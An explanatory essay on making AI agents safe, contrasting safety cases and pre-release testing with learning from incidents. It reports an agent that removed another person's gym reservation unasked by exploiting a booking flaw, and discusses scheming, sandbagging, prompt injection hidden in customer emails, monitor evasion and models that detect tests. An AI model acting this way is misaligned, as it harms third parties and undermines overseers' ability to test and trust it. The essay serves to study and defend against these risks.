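# Proving AI agents safe before release or learning from incidents afterwards

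## What are the two strategies, and what does each assume?

An AI agent is an AI model that is given a goal and a set of tools, then chooses and carries out a series of actions with little supervision. The tools are mostly ordinary software, such as a web browser, a company's database or a payment system. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes agents from chatbots and traditional software. An agent acts directly on the world outside the conversation, for instance on an airline's booking site, whereas a chatbot deals only with its user. It can also work from a loosely worded task instead of the spelled-out procedure that traditional software follows. This flexibility is the main reason for using agents, but it also makes their behaviour hard to predict.

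The people who build and oversee AI agents have two broad strategies for making them safe. Design-time assurance means establishing by analysis, design and testing that a system is acceptably safe before its release. Incident-driven learning means improving safety by detecting, reporting, investigating and correcting failures in use. Engineers developed versions of both for aircraft, missiles and nuclear reactors after the Second World War, and few industries have relied on only one.

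An incident here is an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Chan and colleagues use "incident" for any event that could result in harm, including near misses, while legal definitions tend to be narrower.

Suppose a large online retailer uses an agent to handle refunds. The agent runs one million times a day, and each time it reads a customer's email, checks the order records and issues a payment. A hidden fault makes it pay the wrong account once in every 100,000 runs, on average. This causes about ten wrong payments a day, or 3,650 a year among 365 million runs. A wrong payment is an incident if a stranger receives the money, and a near miss if the account is closed and the bank sends the money back. The same fault causes both, and an engineer could learn as much from the near miss as from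 the incident.

### Establishing safety before release

Assurance starts with a list of hazards, which are conditions that could lead to harm. For the refund agent, the list might include paying the wrong person, paying twice, and obeying instructions that a fraudster has hidden in an email. The team turns the list into a checkable safety claim, such as "the agent pays only the customer who placed the order", and states the conditions under which it holds. The team then gathers evidence from design analysis, test results, and proof that safeguards work. The structured argument linking the claim to the evidence is called a safety case. Reviewers look for gaps in it before someone with the authority to refuse release makes the decision.

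The order of the steps matters. *White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes system safety, the version of this strategy that American missile engineers developed in the 1950s and 1960s. According to figures it cites, engineers make 70 to 90 percent of the design decisions that affect safety in the early phases of a project. They can often remove a hazard they find then. If they find it in a finished plant, they usually have to add protective equipment, which costs more and works less well. The retailer could have built a payment tool that returns money only to the card used for the order, so that the agent never chose an account, but somebody would have had to think of the hazard while designing the tool.

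Proving an agent safe before release assumes, first, that people can foresee the hazards. This is harder than it sounds, because an accident can happen without anything breaking. Leveson describes one at a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water. The programmers had been told that if any fault occurred, the computer should sound an alarm and leave every control as it was. The computer did this when it received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. But catalyst had just been added to the reactor, and the computer had only begun to increase the cooling water, so the flow of water stayed low. The reactor overheated and discharged its contents into the air. Every component had worked as specified. To foresee this accident, an analyst had to imagine a particular combination of correct actions at a particular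 moment, and an agent that chooses its own sequence of actions produces a great many combinations.

There is no reliable method for imagining hazards. Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, called identifying them an art rather than a systematic science because it depends so much on the analyst's experience and creativity. Engineers have rigorous methods for tracing how a hazard might unfold, but they can use them only after an analyst has identified it.

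Second, assurance depends on the system staying as it was when the reviewers assessed it. Rasmussen argued that a risk analysis derives a risk figure from a model of the plant and assumptions about how people will run and maintain it. The figure is valid only while those assumptions hold, so after approval the operators should treat them as specifications and monitor them for the life of the plant. He found that companies typically used the analysis to get the design approved, in documents that nobody had written for the people running the plant. Meanwhile, managers kept cutting costs and adjusting procedures, and could not see when they had broken an assumption that the analysis relied on. The retailer would face the same problem on a shorter timescale, since a new version of the underlying model, a reworded instruction or a different payment provider may each leave it with a safety case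 for an agent it no longer runs.

### Learning from failures in use

Incident-driven learning begins with detection. For example, a customer asks where her refund is, and a clerk notices that the records show it as paid. The clerk files a report. Engineers investigate, and perhaps find that the agent confuses customers who share a name and a postcode. They fix the fault, check that the fix works, and share the lesson with the model's maker and other firms that use the model.

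Aviation engineers called the earlier form of learning from incidents "fly-fix-fly". As Leveson describes it, investigators reconstructed the causes of an accident, engineers acted to prevent another with the same cause, and their measures eventually became part of standards, codes of practice and regulations. The method's main attraction is that nobody has to predict the failure, though it has other requirements.

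Learning from incidents assumes that the failures are survivable. *The History of System Safety* notes that fly-fix-fly worked best with low, slow aircraft, and that nuclear weapons and spacecraft had to be "first-time safe". Four of the American Air Force's 71 Atlas F intercontinental missiles blew up in their silos during operational testing within 18 months of the fleet becoming operational. In one case, Leveson reports, the designers had sized the silo elevator's counterweights for lifting a fuelled missile to the surface and had not considered lowering one. The crew lowered the missile successfully until the last five feet. The investigations produced lessons, but the modifications would have cost so much that the Air Force retired the Atlas F.

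A retailer can survive ten mistaken refunds a day. Whether other errors are survivable depends partly on whether someone can undo them. Chan and colleagues propose "rollbacks", tools that void or reverse an agent's actions, such as mistaken payments, but these do little for a customer whose private messages a stranger has read.

Learning from incidents also requires that failures be visible. Rasmussen contrasted a driver in the Paris rush hour, who sees the effect of a slip at once and corrects it, with a technician in a plant with several layers of protection, who may disable one layer and see nothing happen because the others still hold. Such latent errors can stay in the system until enough of them coincide. Rasmussen concluded that shortening the time errors stay hidden would improve safety more than making them rarer. With AI agents, whoever runs the agent may not see the harm it does.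 Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that passes infectious code to another company's agent, where only the second agent's operator sees the result. In the refund example, the person who receives the money has little reason to report it.

Finally, similar failures have to be likely to recur, or there is nothing to apply the lesson to. Leveson attributes much of the success of fly-fix-fly in commercial aviation to conservative design, since new airliners resemble their predecessors closely enough for old accidents to be informative. When manufacturers introduced electronic flight controls and screen-based cockpits, accident rates on those aircraft went up, and pilots began to make different types of errors. Risk analysts for the 1999 launch of the American military satellite Milstar also relied on past failures, considering only the problems of previous launches. They rated the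 preparation of certain software constants as low risk because it had never caused trouble. That step was a critical factor in the loss of the $800 million satellite, which ended up in a useless orbit, and its $433 million launcher.

### Wildavsky and Collingridge

The general form of the dispute comes from two writers on technology policy. Aaron Wildavsky, an American political scientist, wrote to *American Scientist* in April 1979, days after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. In the letter, headed *Trial Without Error* (1979), he attacked the idea that nobody should try a technology without a guarantee against mistakes. He argued that society learns by making errors and overcoming them, and that a rule against errors rules out anything new. He also argued that possible harms are endless compared with those that have occurred, so a society that guards against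 every harm it can imagine will have fewer resources left to deal with the one that happens.

Wildavsky called the two strategies anticipation and resilience, and developed the contrast in *Searching for Safety* (1988). Anticipation means predicting dangers and preventing them before they do damage. Resilience is the ability to cope with unexpected dangers once they appear, and he thought it was usually the better strategy. According to Short's review essay *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise* (1990), Wildavsky thought anticipation was better only where people can predict what will change and also know what to do about it. Without both, he leaned towards resilience, reasoning that preventive measures based on poor knowledge may do more harm than good.

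Anticipation and resilience match assurance and learning only roughly. Wildavsky mostly had government regulation in mind when he wrote of anticipation, but a company can build a safety case without a regulator. Resilience does not always involve learning. *Defining the boundaries and operational concepts of resilience*, a paper from a health care research programme, describes Wildavsky's distinction between passive resilience, returning to normal procedures, and active resilience, using the shock to improve. A retailer that repays each customer who complains but changes nothing is resilient in the passive sense, and will still be making ten wrong payments a day next year.

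Wildavsky was also less one-sided than his slogans. He accepted that society should sometimes prevent large-scale harm in advance, and in the 1979 letter he wrote that the choice is mostly about the balance between anticipation and resilience, since relying only on resilience would overload the capacity to respond. He suggested guarding against the most likely and most dangerous harms and dealing with the rest as they came. Short still thought that Wildavsky had slanted his argument. Many hazards that Wildavsky counted as new were old ones that scientists had discovered through research and monitoring, and some of that monitoring existed because governments had been more anticipatory than he liked. Short also objected on grounds of fairness that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society but said little about who received them. The refund agent raises the same concern, because the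 retailer saves on wages while a customer goes without her money.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that to avoid a technology's bad effects, people must know what those effects are and still be able to change the technology. The two conditions seldom hold at the same time, a problem now known as the Collingridge dilemma. *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) explains the argument using Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 it was easy to change the design and use of cars, but nobody could foresee smog or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see the damage, change had become slow and expensive because other technologies had come to depend on the car.

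An engineer can alter an agent in an afternoon, but the organization around it is harder to change. If a retailer has closed its refunds department, switching the agent off means nobody gets a refund.

Collingridge gave up on prediction and recommended decisions that are easy to correct, where mistakes can be found quickly and cheaply, do little harm in the meantime, and are inexpensive to fix. This closely matches the strategy of learning from incidents. Croy objects that making decisions correctable costs money, and that nobody can tell how much to spend without some idea of which mistakes to expect and how bad they will be. For example, nobody in 1908 could have estimated the cost of a system for monitoring air pollution. I think the objection is sound, though it is more an argument against relying on correction alone than against correction itself.

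Learning from incidents also requires some foresight. Investigators will not be able to trace the fault unless the retailer decides before the first run to record which account each payment went to.

### When is an agent released?

Both strategies rely on a line between before and after release. That line is fairly clear for an airliner, because an aircraft that exists only as a design cannot crash, but it is less clear for an AI agent, which can do damage well before its release.

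Some of that risk comes from training. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which the agent tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Qi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, note that the common methods need constraints to keep the agent safe while it explores. Developers can avoid live exploration by training only on records of past actions, but then the agent may behave unpredictably if the real setting differs even slightly from the records. Testing raises a similar problem, since a realistic test of a refund agent needs something very like a real payment system. A company may also use an agent on its own code and accounts long before customers use it.

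The distinction is just as unclear on the other side. Qi and colleagues include learning in an agent's normal working cycle, during which it may update its memory and even the policy by which it chooses actions. Chan and colleagues add that copies of one agent may behave differently because they can have different tools, memory and users. Approval of one copy is therefore weak evidence that another with wider permissions is safe.

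For the refund agent, "release" could mean the day the developer first sells access to the model, the day the retailer connects the agent to live payments, or the day the retailer lets it approve refunds of £5,000 instead of £50. Once connected to live payments, the agent can send money to the wrong account, even in a trial where the only customers are the retailer's own staff.

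## How is an agent argued to be safe before release?

Whichever moment the retailer treats as release, somebody has to decide whether the agent may go ahead. A safety case gives that person an argument to judge. Its author states a top claim about the whole system and keeps dividing it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, note that the reviewer may come from inside or outside the company, and that the board or a regulator may make the decision. The system is presumed unsafe at the start, so a gap in the argument counts against release.

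Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, uses an insulin pump as a small example. The top claim is "Infusion pump is adequately safe for routine use". Almost every word of it needs to be made precise, so Hawkins attaches the design document that identifies the pump, the guide that describes routine use, and a definition of "adequately safe". The definition requires the risk from each hazard to be as low as reasonably practicable, a British standard under which a company may stop reducing a risk when further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the gain. The hazard log, a running list of known hazards, has three entries: low blood sugar, high blood sugar, and infection. Each becomes a claim that needs its own support.

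A safety case differs from a checklist because it includes an argument for why the system is safe. The guidelines for aircraft software list 71 objectives for the most critical programs but do not explain why meeting them makes the software safe enough (Rushby, 2015, *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases*). The author of a safety case has to supply that explanation. It will fall short of proof, because nobody can test every path through even a moderately large program. There is also no generally accepted way to measure how strong such an argument is, so reviewers have to rely on judgement.

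### From nuclear reactors to AI models

British nuclear engineers began writing safety cases after the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, and an Act made them compulsory in 1965. Under the licence conditions that go with the Act, the nuclear regulator, ONR, requires an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and periodic reviews of each case.

Early safety cases were narratives about the design. According to Rushby, this became a problem in the late 1970s, when Britain was considering an American type of reactor that used computers for several functions, including emergency shutdown. The engineers had no good way to fit computers into the narrative, so they began to require an explicit argument connecting the evidence to the safety goals. Even then, three researchers reported in 1995 that they always had to annotate and cross-reference industrial safety cases to find the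 argument.

A safety argument can be drawn as a diagram, with boxes for the claims and evidence and arrows connecting them. Two similar-looking notations for this are Goal Structuring Notation, from the University of York, and Claims-Argument-Evidence, from the consultancy Adelard. Users of the York notation concentrate on the overall structure, while users of Adelard's write more about why each step holds.

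Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters, notably the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform, which killed 167 people. Interest in using them for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, grew sharply in 2024. Feakins, Habli and Morgan note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) that the UK's AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority that year, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have since included them in their safety policies.

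Most early examples use an "inability argument", which holds that a model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, the developer must show that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with 1,000 or more deaths is below one in ten million, and must write a new case once the model improves by more than a stated margin. An inability argument is little use to the retailer, whose agent cannot do its job unless it can pay people.

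### A safety case for the refund agent

The retailer's team would begin with hazard analysis. One standard method, fault tree analysis, starts from a bad outcome and works back to the combinations of causes that could produce it. Another, failure mode and effects analysis, starts from each part and traces what would follow if it failed. Both can miss accidents like the one at the chemical reactor, where every part worked as specified. With STPA, a method that Leveson helped to develop, the team would go through each action a controller can take and work out when it would be unsafe. For "pay a refund", the unsafe cases include paying the wrong account, paying twice, paying before the goods come back, and not paying at all.

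Feakins and colleagues say that safety engineers next remove a hazard if they can. If they can't, they make the harm less likely or less severe, then record the remaining risk and who has accepted it. Suppose the retailer has decided against limiting refunds to the original card, because too many customers' cards have expired.

Its top claim might then be "The refund agent is acceptably safe for paying refunds on orders from our own website". The stated context would fix the model version, the instructions, the tools and the payment provider. It would also define "acceptably safe", perhaps as no more than one wrong payment in a million runs, or about one a day, with a limit on the size of each. The claims beneath it might include these four:

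| Hazard | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent pays the wrong person | The agent chooses the account of the customer who placed the order | Test runs on past requests, including customers who share a name and postcode | Future requests resemble past ones, and the model stays the same |
| A fraudster hides instructions in an email | The agent ignores instructions that customers' emails contain | Attacks by hired testers | The testers tried what fraudsters will try |
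| A wrong payment is large | No refund above £50 leaves without a clerk's approval | Inspection of the payment service's code, and attempts to get £51 through | The agent has no other route to the money and cannot give the approval itself |
| The agent pays twice | The payment service rejects a second refund for the same item | Inspection of the code, and repeated requests | Every refund carries a correct item number |

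The claims that the agent will choose the right account and ignore hidden instructions are predictions about the model's behaviour, based on samples that can mislead. The fault in this example occurs once in 100,000 runs, so a test of 10,000 runs would probably miss it. The retailer would then release the agent in good faith, with an error rate ten times what it had claimed.

Ordinary software enforces the £50 limit and the block on second refunds. The payment service refuses any larger refund that lacks a clerk's approval, whether the agent has misread an order, fallen for a fraud or begun to behave differently after an update. An engineer can check this without predicting what the model will do.

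The £50 limit has to apply to the whole order, because otherwise the agent could split a £500 refund into ten payments of £50. The retailer would also want a daily ceiling, because a limit on each order does not limit the total. Ten wrong payments a day of up to £50 would cost at most £500, but if a bad update made every run go wrong, a million payments of £50 would cost £50 million. Limits on payments also will not stop the agent from sending one customer's address to another.

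Hawkins asks authors to look for challenges to each layer of claims before going further. A rebuttal is evidence that a claim is false, such as a trial in which the agent paid the wrong customer. An undercutting challenge weakens the support for a claim without showing that the claim is false. For instance, the retailer might discover that all the fraudulent test emails were written by its own staff, none of whom knew much about fraud.

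### Lu and Bengio's architecture

In *AI Safety*, Lu and Bengio (2026) propose putting many more controls of this kind around an agent. One incident behind their proposal, reported by ABC News in August 2026, began when an Australian man asked his personal agent whether it could move him up from fourth place on a gym class waiting list. The agent found that the gym's booking system did not check who was cancelling a reservation. It tested the weakness by removing the first person on the list, which moved the man up to third. The man had not asked for this and told the agent to undo it, but the agent could not restore the reservation.

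In Lu and Bengio's design, software called a scaffold plans the work and proposes each action, while a separate layer called the harness controls the agent's information, tools, permissions and network connections. Before any action with serious consequences, independent checks supply evidence about its likely effects, whether the agent has the authority to take it, and whether the agent has identified the target correctly. The harness can then allow the action, restrict it, ask for a new plan, refer the decision to a person or switch to a safe fallback. A monitor outside this loop receives copies of the agent's actions through a one-way channel. It does not query the agent or write anything where the agent could read it, since a capable agent might behave differently if it detected the monitoring.

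Some of the evidence would come from a second AI model, the Predictor, which is part of a research programme called Scientist AI. The Predictor has no goals in the world and only estimates how likely events are. For example, if the scaffold proposed installing a software patch, the Predictor would estimate the chances that the patch repairs the fault, interrupts an essential service or opens a new weakness. The system would then compare those estimates with thresholds set by people. The Predictor's training does not reward it for the effects of its predictions, which should remove any incentive to manipulate people. The training data also keep statements separate from facts, so a company's announcement that its product is safe counts only as evidence that the company made the announcement.

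Lu and Bengio describe a design but report no tests of it. In a safety case, the harness and the Predictor would need different support. An engineer can inspect the harness's rules, but the Predictor is another model, and its behaviour would need its own evidence. A rule would probably have been enough in the gym case, because the agent used functions that the normal booking page did not offer, and a harness could have limited it to the functions on that page. The Predictor would be more useful against harmful actions that nobody had thought to forbid.

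### The review of Google DeepMind's safety case

In 2025 Google DeepMind published a safety case for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Google DeepMind argued that to cause severe harm, a scheming model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of its own circumstances. It then argued from test results that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both.

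Six reviewers examined this argument for about a day a week over three months and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, April 2026). They used Assurance 2.0, a method that Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby set out in 2021. Bloomfield was one of the reviewers, so their review was not an independent trial of the method.

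Under Assurance 2.0, no credible doubt should remain that could change the conclusion. Reviewers look for "defeaters", reasons to doubt a claim or its support, and the author has to resolve each one or justify accepting the risk it leaves. Reviewers also ask how much more likely a piece of evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that a model without stealth would fail a stealth test 95 percent of the time, and a model with stealth only 5 percent. A failed test is then 19 times as likely from the model without stealth, so it is strong evidence that the tested model lacks stealth. But if a stealthy model would fail on purpose half the time, which researchers call sandbagging, its failure rate rises to 52.5 percent and the ratio drops to about 1.8, so a failed test shows very little. The reviewers used verbal grades such as "moderate" and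 "weak" instead of publishing ratios, because they found the underlying probabilities too subjective.

They rated the test results as moderate evidence that the model did badly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but as weak evidence that it lacked the stealth or awareness to do harm in real use.

They also disputed the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a mistaken software change sent over four million orders to the market in 45 minutes. In each case, people with privileged access made one damaging change without hiding anything, and ordinary controls failed to stop it.

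The CrowdStrike example is stronger because Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe financial harm. Both incidents were also accidents, and a deliberate saboteur might leave more traces. Still, Google DeepMind had supported its premise with little more than a comparison to human employees, claiming that ordinary oversight had kept them from doing severe harm. The two examples are enough to put that claim in doubt.

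The reviewers wrote three "counter-cases", structured arguments against relying on the original case. In one, they challenged the use of behavioural tests as the main evidence. In another, they questioned human oversight, because AI systems work faster than people, produce more than people can read, and may all make the same mistake at once. The people checking them also get tired and come to trust the machine. The clerk who approves refunds above £50 would face the same pressures. In the last, they argued that testing a product is not enough without evidence about the organization that built it.

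The reviewers could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had written it as research. The case did not define severe harm, so they had to supply their own definition. They also could not tell whether "the model" included tools and memory, or whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. They found no proof that the model had not been sandbagging. Because so many defeaters remained open, they could not assess the remaining risk or how much confidence the top claim deserved.

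Barrett and colleagues reviewed the case by the standards for a real deployment decision, though its purpose is uncertain. If it was only research, the missing documents matter less, but the weakness in the stealth premise remains. The reviewers also praised the case as unusually explicit and attributed its gaps to the state of the field. Their single round of review took about four months of one person's working time, and they left open whether anyone could do it faster.

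### Safety over the whole life of a system

Feakins and colleagues object more generally that most AI safety cases are written only to show that a finished model is safe to deploy, whereas safety engineers maintain a case from the first design decisions until the system's retirement. They point out that an aircraft is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and that test flights without a crash are only part of the evidence. A developer who finds nothing wrong with a finished model has much less evidence that it is safe.

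For example, a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. The developer would record that the training data contain dangerous information, and that there is too much data to remove all of that information. The next entries would describe how the developer trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, why that training is imperfect, and what further safeguard the developer added. A named person would then accept the remaining risk or demand more work. A reader could follow the whole history, including choices made long before any test of the final model.

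AI researchers often justify safety cases by pointing to their use in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. Feakins and colleagues object that researchers who leave out those industries' methods cannot cite their experience as support. This objection is fair, though it applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who mention that some industries start the case before development and keep it up to date.

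Covering an agent's whole life is difficult when one company trains the model and another deploys it. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) observe that developers discover much of what an AI model can do only after training it, and that a supplier may update the model without the customer's control or even knowledge.

The retailer cannot document training decisions it never saw. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) had the same problem in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, where they built a case for a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its product code. The company's case needed to include a safety case for the model itself, but frontier developers do not currently supply these to customers. Until they do, the retailer's strongest claims will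 be about the parts it controls, such as the payment service.

### Leveson's critique and the replies

Leveson is the best-known critic of safety cases. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, Leveson (2011) warned that confirmation bias will lead people whose task is to argue that a system is safe to look for evidence that it is and overlook evidence that it is not. Hawkins identifies two further problems that Leveson raises. Companies often write the case after finishing the design, when it is too late to change the design much, and many treat the case as paperwork.

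A Nimrod, a British military aircraft, was lost over Afghanistan in 2006. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the inquiry, called its safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" and found that it had missed the key dangers. He also concluded that a carefully prepared case would have prevented the loss. The accident is therefore good evidence that a bad safety case can give false confidence, but weaker evidence against safety cases in general.

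In *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*, Wilkinson accepted the point about confirmation bias but thought Leveson had neglected the remedy, which is rigorous challenge by a regulator. He had worked on Britain's offshore safety case rules as a regulator, so he was not neutral. His remedy applies to AI agents only where someone independent has the skill to challenge a safety case and the power to act on the result. Hawkins wants authors to challenge their own claims as they write, with independent review afterwards. Independent review seems hard to do without, since outside reviewers found new weaknesses in Google DeepMind's safety case even after its authors had listed some themselves.

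It is harder to establish whether safety cases prevent accidents. Leveson wrote that some industries using them, such as offshore oil, had much higher accident rates. Wilkinson objected that she gave no source and that North Sea figures did not support her claim. Rushby writes that reportable accidents in Britain's offshore industry fell by more than 75 percent within a decade of the change to safety cases. But other things also changed in that decade, and Wilkinson conceded that the effect of safety cases is hard to separate from other factors.

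Habli, Alexander and Hawkins admit in *Safety Cases* that the evidence for the value of safety cases is poor, although Habli and Hawkins have both spent years developing the method. The main study of effectiveness relied on published literature and interviews, and practitioners who like safety cases may be wrong about what the method achieves. *Safety Cases* rejects the charge that companies only ever write safety cases at the end of development, and adds that most other safety activities lack good evidence too. Even so, the record in other industries is a weaker reason for using safety cases on AI than many supporters assume.

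Some AI researchers share Leveson's worry. Feakins and colleagues discuss Ryan Greenblatt's objection that writing safety cases would harm developers' reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Their reply is that a properly run safety case is a way to collect evidence about risk throughout development. That would require the developer to start early and record bad news, which a company in a hurry to release may not do.

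AI has also made the paperwork problem worse, because a model can now write a coherent safety case that nobody at the company understands. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues would require the person who approves a release to show that they can explain the case, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. The researchers have devised tests for this but have not yet tried them on anyone. A retailer could start by asking the manager who approves the refund agent what would happen to the £50 limit if the company changed its payment provider.

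## How much can testing before release prove?

The retailer's safety case defined "acceptably safe" as no more than one wrong payment in a million runs, and its evidence included a set of test runs. Even if every test goes well, there is a limit to how low a failure rate the tests can establish, which we can calculate with simple algebra.

### The rule of three

Suppose the agent fails in a fraction p of its runs, and that one run has no effect on another. The chance that a single run is clean is 1 − p, so the chance that n runs in a row are clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The larger p is, the less likely a long clean streak becomes. Statisticians usually set the upper bound at the value of p that would give such a streak only a 5 percent chance:

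(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

If n independent, representative runs show no failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. The bound is the failure rate p that satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996, and because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, p is about 3/n. An agent with a failure rate above the bound would complete n runs without a failure less than one time in twenty. This does not mean that the true rate has a 95 percent chance of being below the bound.

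| Clean test runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day still possible at a million runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

After 10,000 clean runs, the retailer cannot rule out 300 wrong payments a day. The refund agent has a hidden fault that causes a wrong payment once in 100,000 runs, so a test of 10,000 runs would miss it about 90 percent of the time. The safety case needs a test of three million runs, which would produce about 30 wrong payments and disprove its claim.

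The retailer's normal traffic would produce three million runs in three days, but before release the team would have to create millions of realistic emails with matching order records. It would also need a reliable way to check each payment, because a failure that the checker misses counts as a clean run.

A single wrong payment in 300,000 runs would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 63,000. The engineers would presumably fix the cause, but strictly the count should then restart at zero, since the earlier runs tested a different agent.

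### Very high reliability

Some systems have to be far more reliable than a refund agent. For the most critical aircraft systems, the usual target is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours of flight. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing can establish such a figure. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies side by side would still take more than three centuries.

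Butler and Finelli also rejected the idea of reducing the testing needed by having separate teams write several versions of a program and using the majority's output. Three fairly reliable programs would make one extremely reliable system only if they failed independently, and programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. Showing that the versions fail independently would take as much testing as the method was supposed to save.

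Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered someone who knew nothing about a program before watching it run for t hours without failing. Under one common way of representing that initial ignorance, the chance that the program survives another s hours is t/(t + s), which is one half when s equals t. By the same reasoning, after 10,000 runs without a failure, the retailer has an even chance of another 10,000, which the live agent would complete in about 14 minutes. Anyone who expects a billion safe hours after a thousand-hour test must be relying mostly on what they believed before the test.

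These results matter less for the refund agent than for an agent that could do irreversible damage in one action. A retailer with enough money could run enough tests to show a failure rate below one in a million, if the assumptions behind the rule of three held.

### Understanding the design

Airlines nevertheless fly aircraft whose reliability nobody could have established by testing. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, attribute confidence in these aircraft to the engineers' near-complete understanding of how the system works, what its hazards are, how the design deals with each one, and how they can be sure that the finished product follows the design. Testing supports that understanding, but they think it is enough on its own only for everyday risks.

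*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) divides the traditional route to a safety case into eight steps. One is checking that the safety requirements cover the hazards, and a later one is verifying that the finished system meets those requirements.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no accident of a modern aircraft has come from a failure of verification, the step that checks software against its requirements, even though the methods are mostly code reviews, automated code analysis and testing. They trace the accidents to requirements that did not cover the hazards. In the fatal Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the software acted on a faulty reading from a single sensor. The requirements had not dealt with that hazard, so more tests against them would not have helped much.

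Machine learning makes the process harder in two ways. Developers train a model on examples, so nobody can specify in advance how it will work and then check it against that specification. A general-purpose model also goes into thousands of products, so its developer does not know the environment or the hazards. The retailer knows more about those, but it cannot see how the model works.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore advise trusting the learned part as little as possible and surrounding it with simpler components, called guards, that engineers can understand fully. The £50 limit in the payment service is a guard. They admit that many guards would themselves need machine learning. For example, a guard on a self-driving car has to recognise other vehicles. A guard that checked whether the refund agent's emails gave away somebody else's address would also need machine learning.

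They also mention proposals for "guaranteed safe" AI, which would provide mathematical guarantees about a system's behaviour, but consider them speculative. Until such a proposal works, evidence about what the model itself will do has to come mainly from testing, so it matters whether test runs are representative and independent.

### Do the tests resemble real use?

Tests written by a retailer's staff are likely to be tidier than real emails. Customers write in anger, in three languages, or about an order from a different shop. Fraudsters are a worse problem because they change their methods once the agent is live and they can see what works. If the agent passes every test, the result gives an upper bound on its failure rate for requests like those tested, but its failure rate on other requests may be far above that bound.

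The tests may also be less independent than they look. Suppose the team writes 200 emails and has a model produce 50 variants of each, for 10,000 test runs. If a fault depends on the situation in the original email, the variants add almost no evidence. The rule of three should then use 200 tests, not 10,000, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1.5 percent, or 15,000 failures a day.

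*Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) describes several ways in which agents violate the assumptions of classical software testing. An agent may act differently when an engineer repeats the same test. Its failures often come from interactions between planning, memory and tools, even when each part has passed its own tests. Instructions such as "escalate appropriately" are too vague to give a clear pass or fail. Outside services and users keep changing, and the agent's own behaviour may change as its memory fills up or its supplier updates it.

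That last problem has attracted little research. Of the 262 papers that Mirto and colleagues classified, 105 dealt mainly with behaviour and only 14 with whether a result stays valid over time. One person screened the papers, and the counts do not measure quality, but the imbalance is large.

Test results, like a safety case, go out of date when the model, tools or instructions change. They keep some value, because a change such as a reworded greeting is unlikely to affect which account the agent pays. But nobody can be sure which changes are harmless. The retailer could rerun all three million tests after each change, or rerun only some of them and accept some risk. If it changes the agent every week, it will probably rerun only some.

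### Models that recognise tests

An AI model may suspect, rightly or wrongly, that it is being tested. This is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, explains that a model aware of the test and capable of deception could appear harmless during it and behave differently after release.

Anthropic released its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. On 2 December, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), the model considered in 96 percent of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests whether it was being evaluated. The figure does not measure how often the model concluded that it was being evaluated, or whether it then acted differently.

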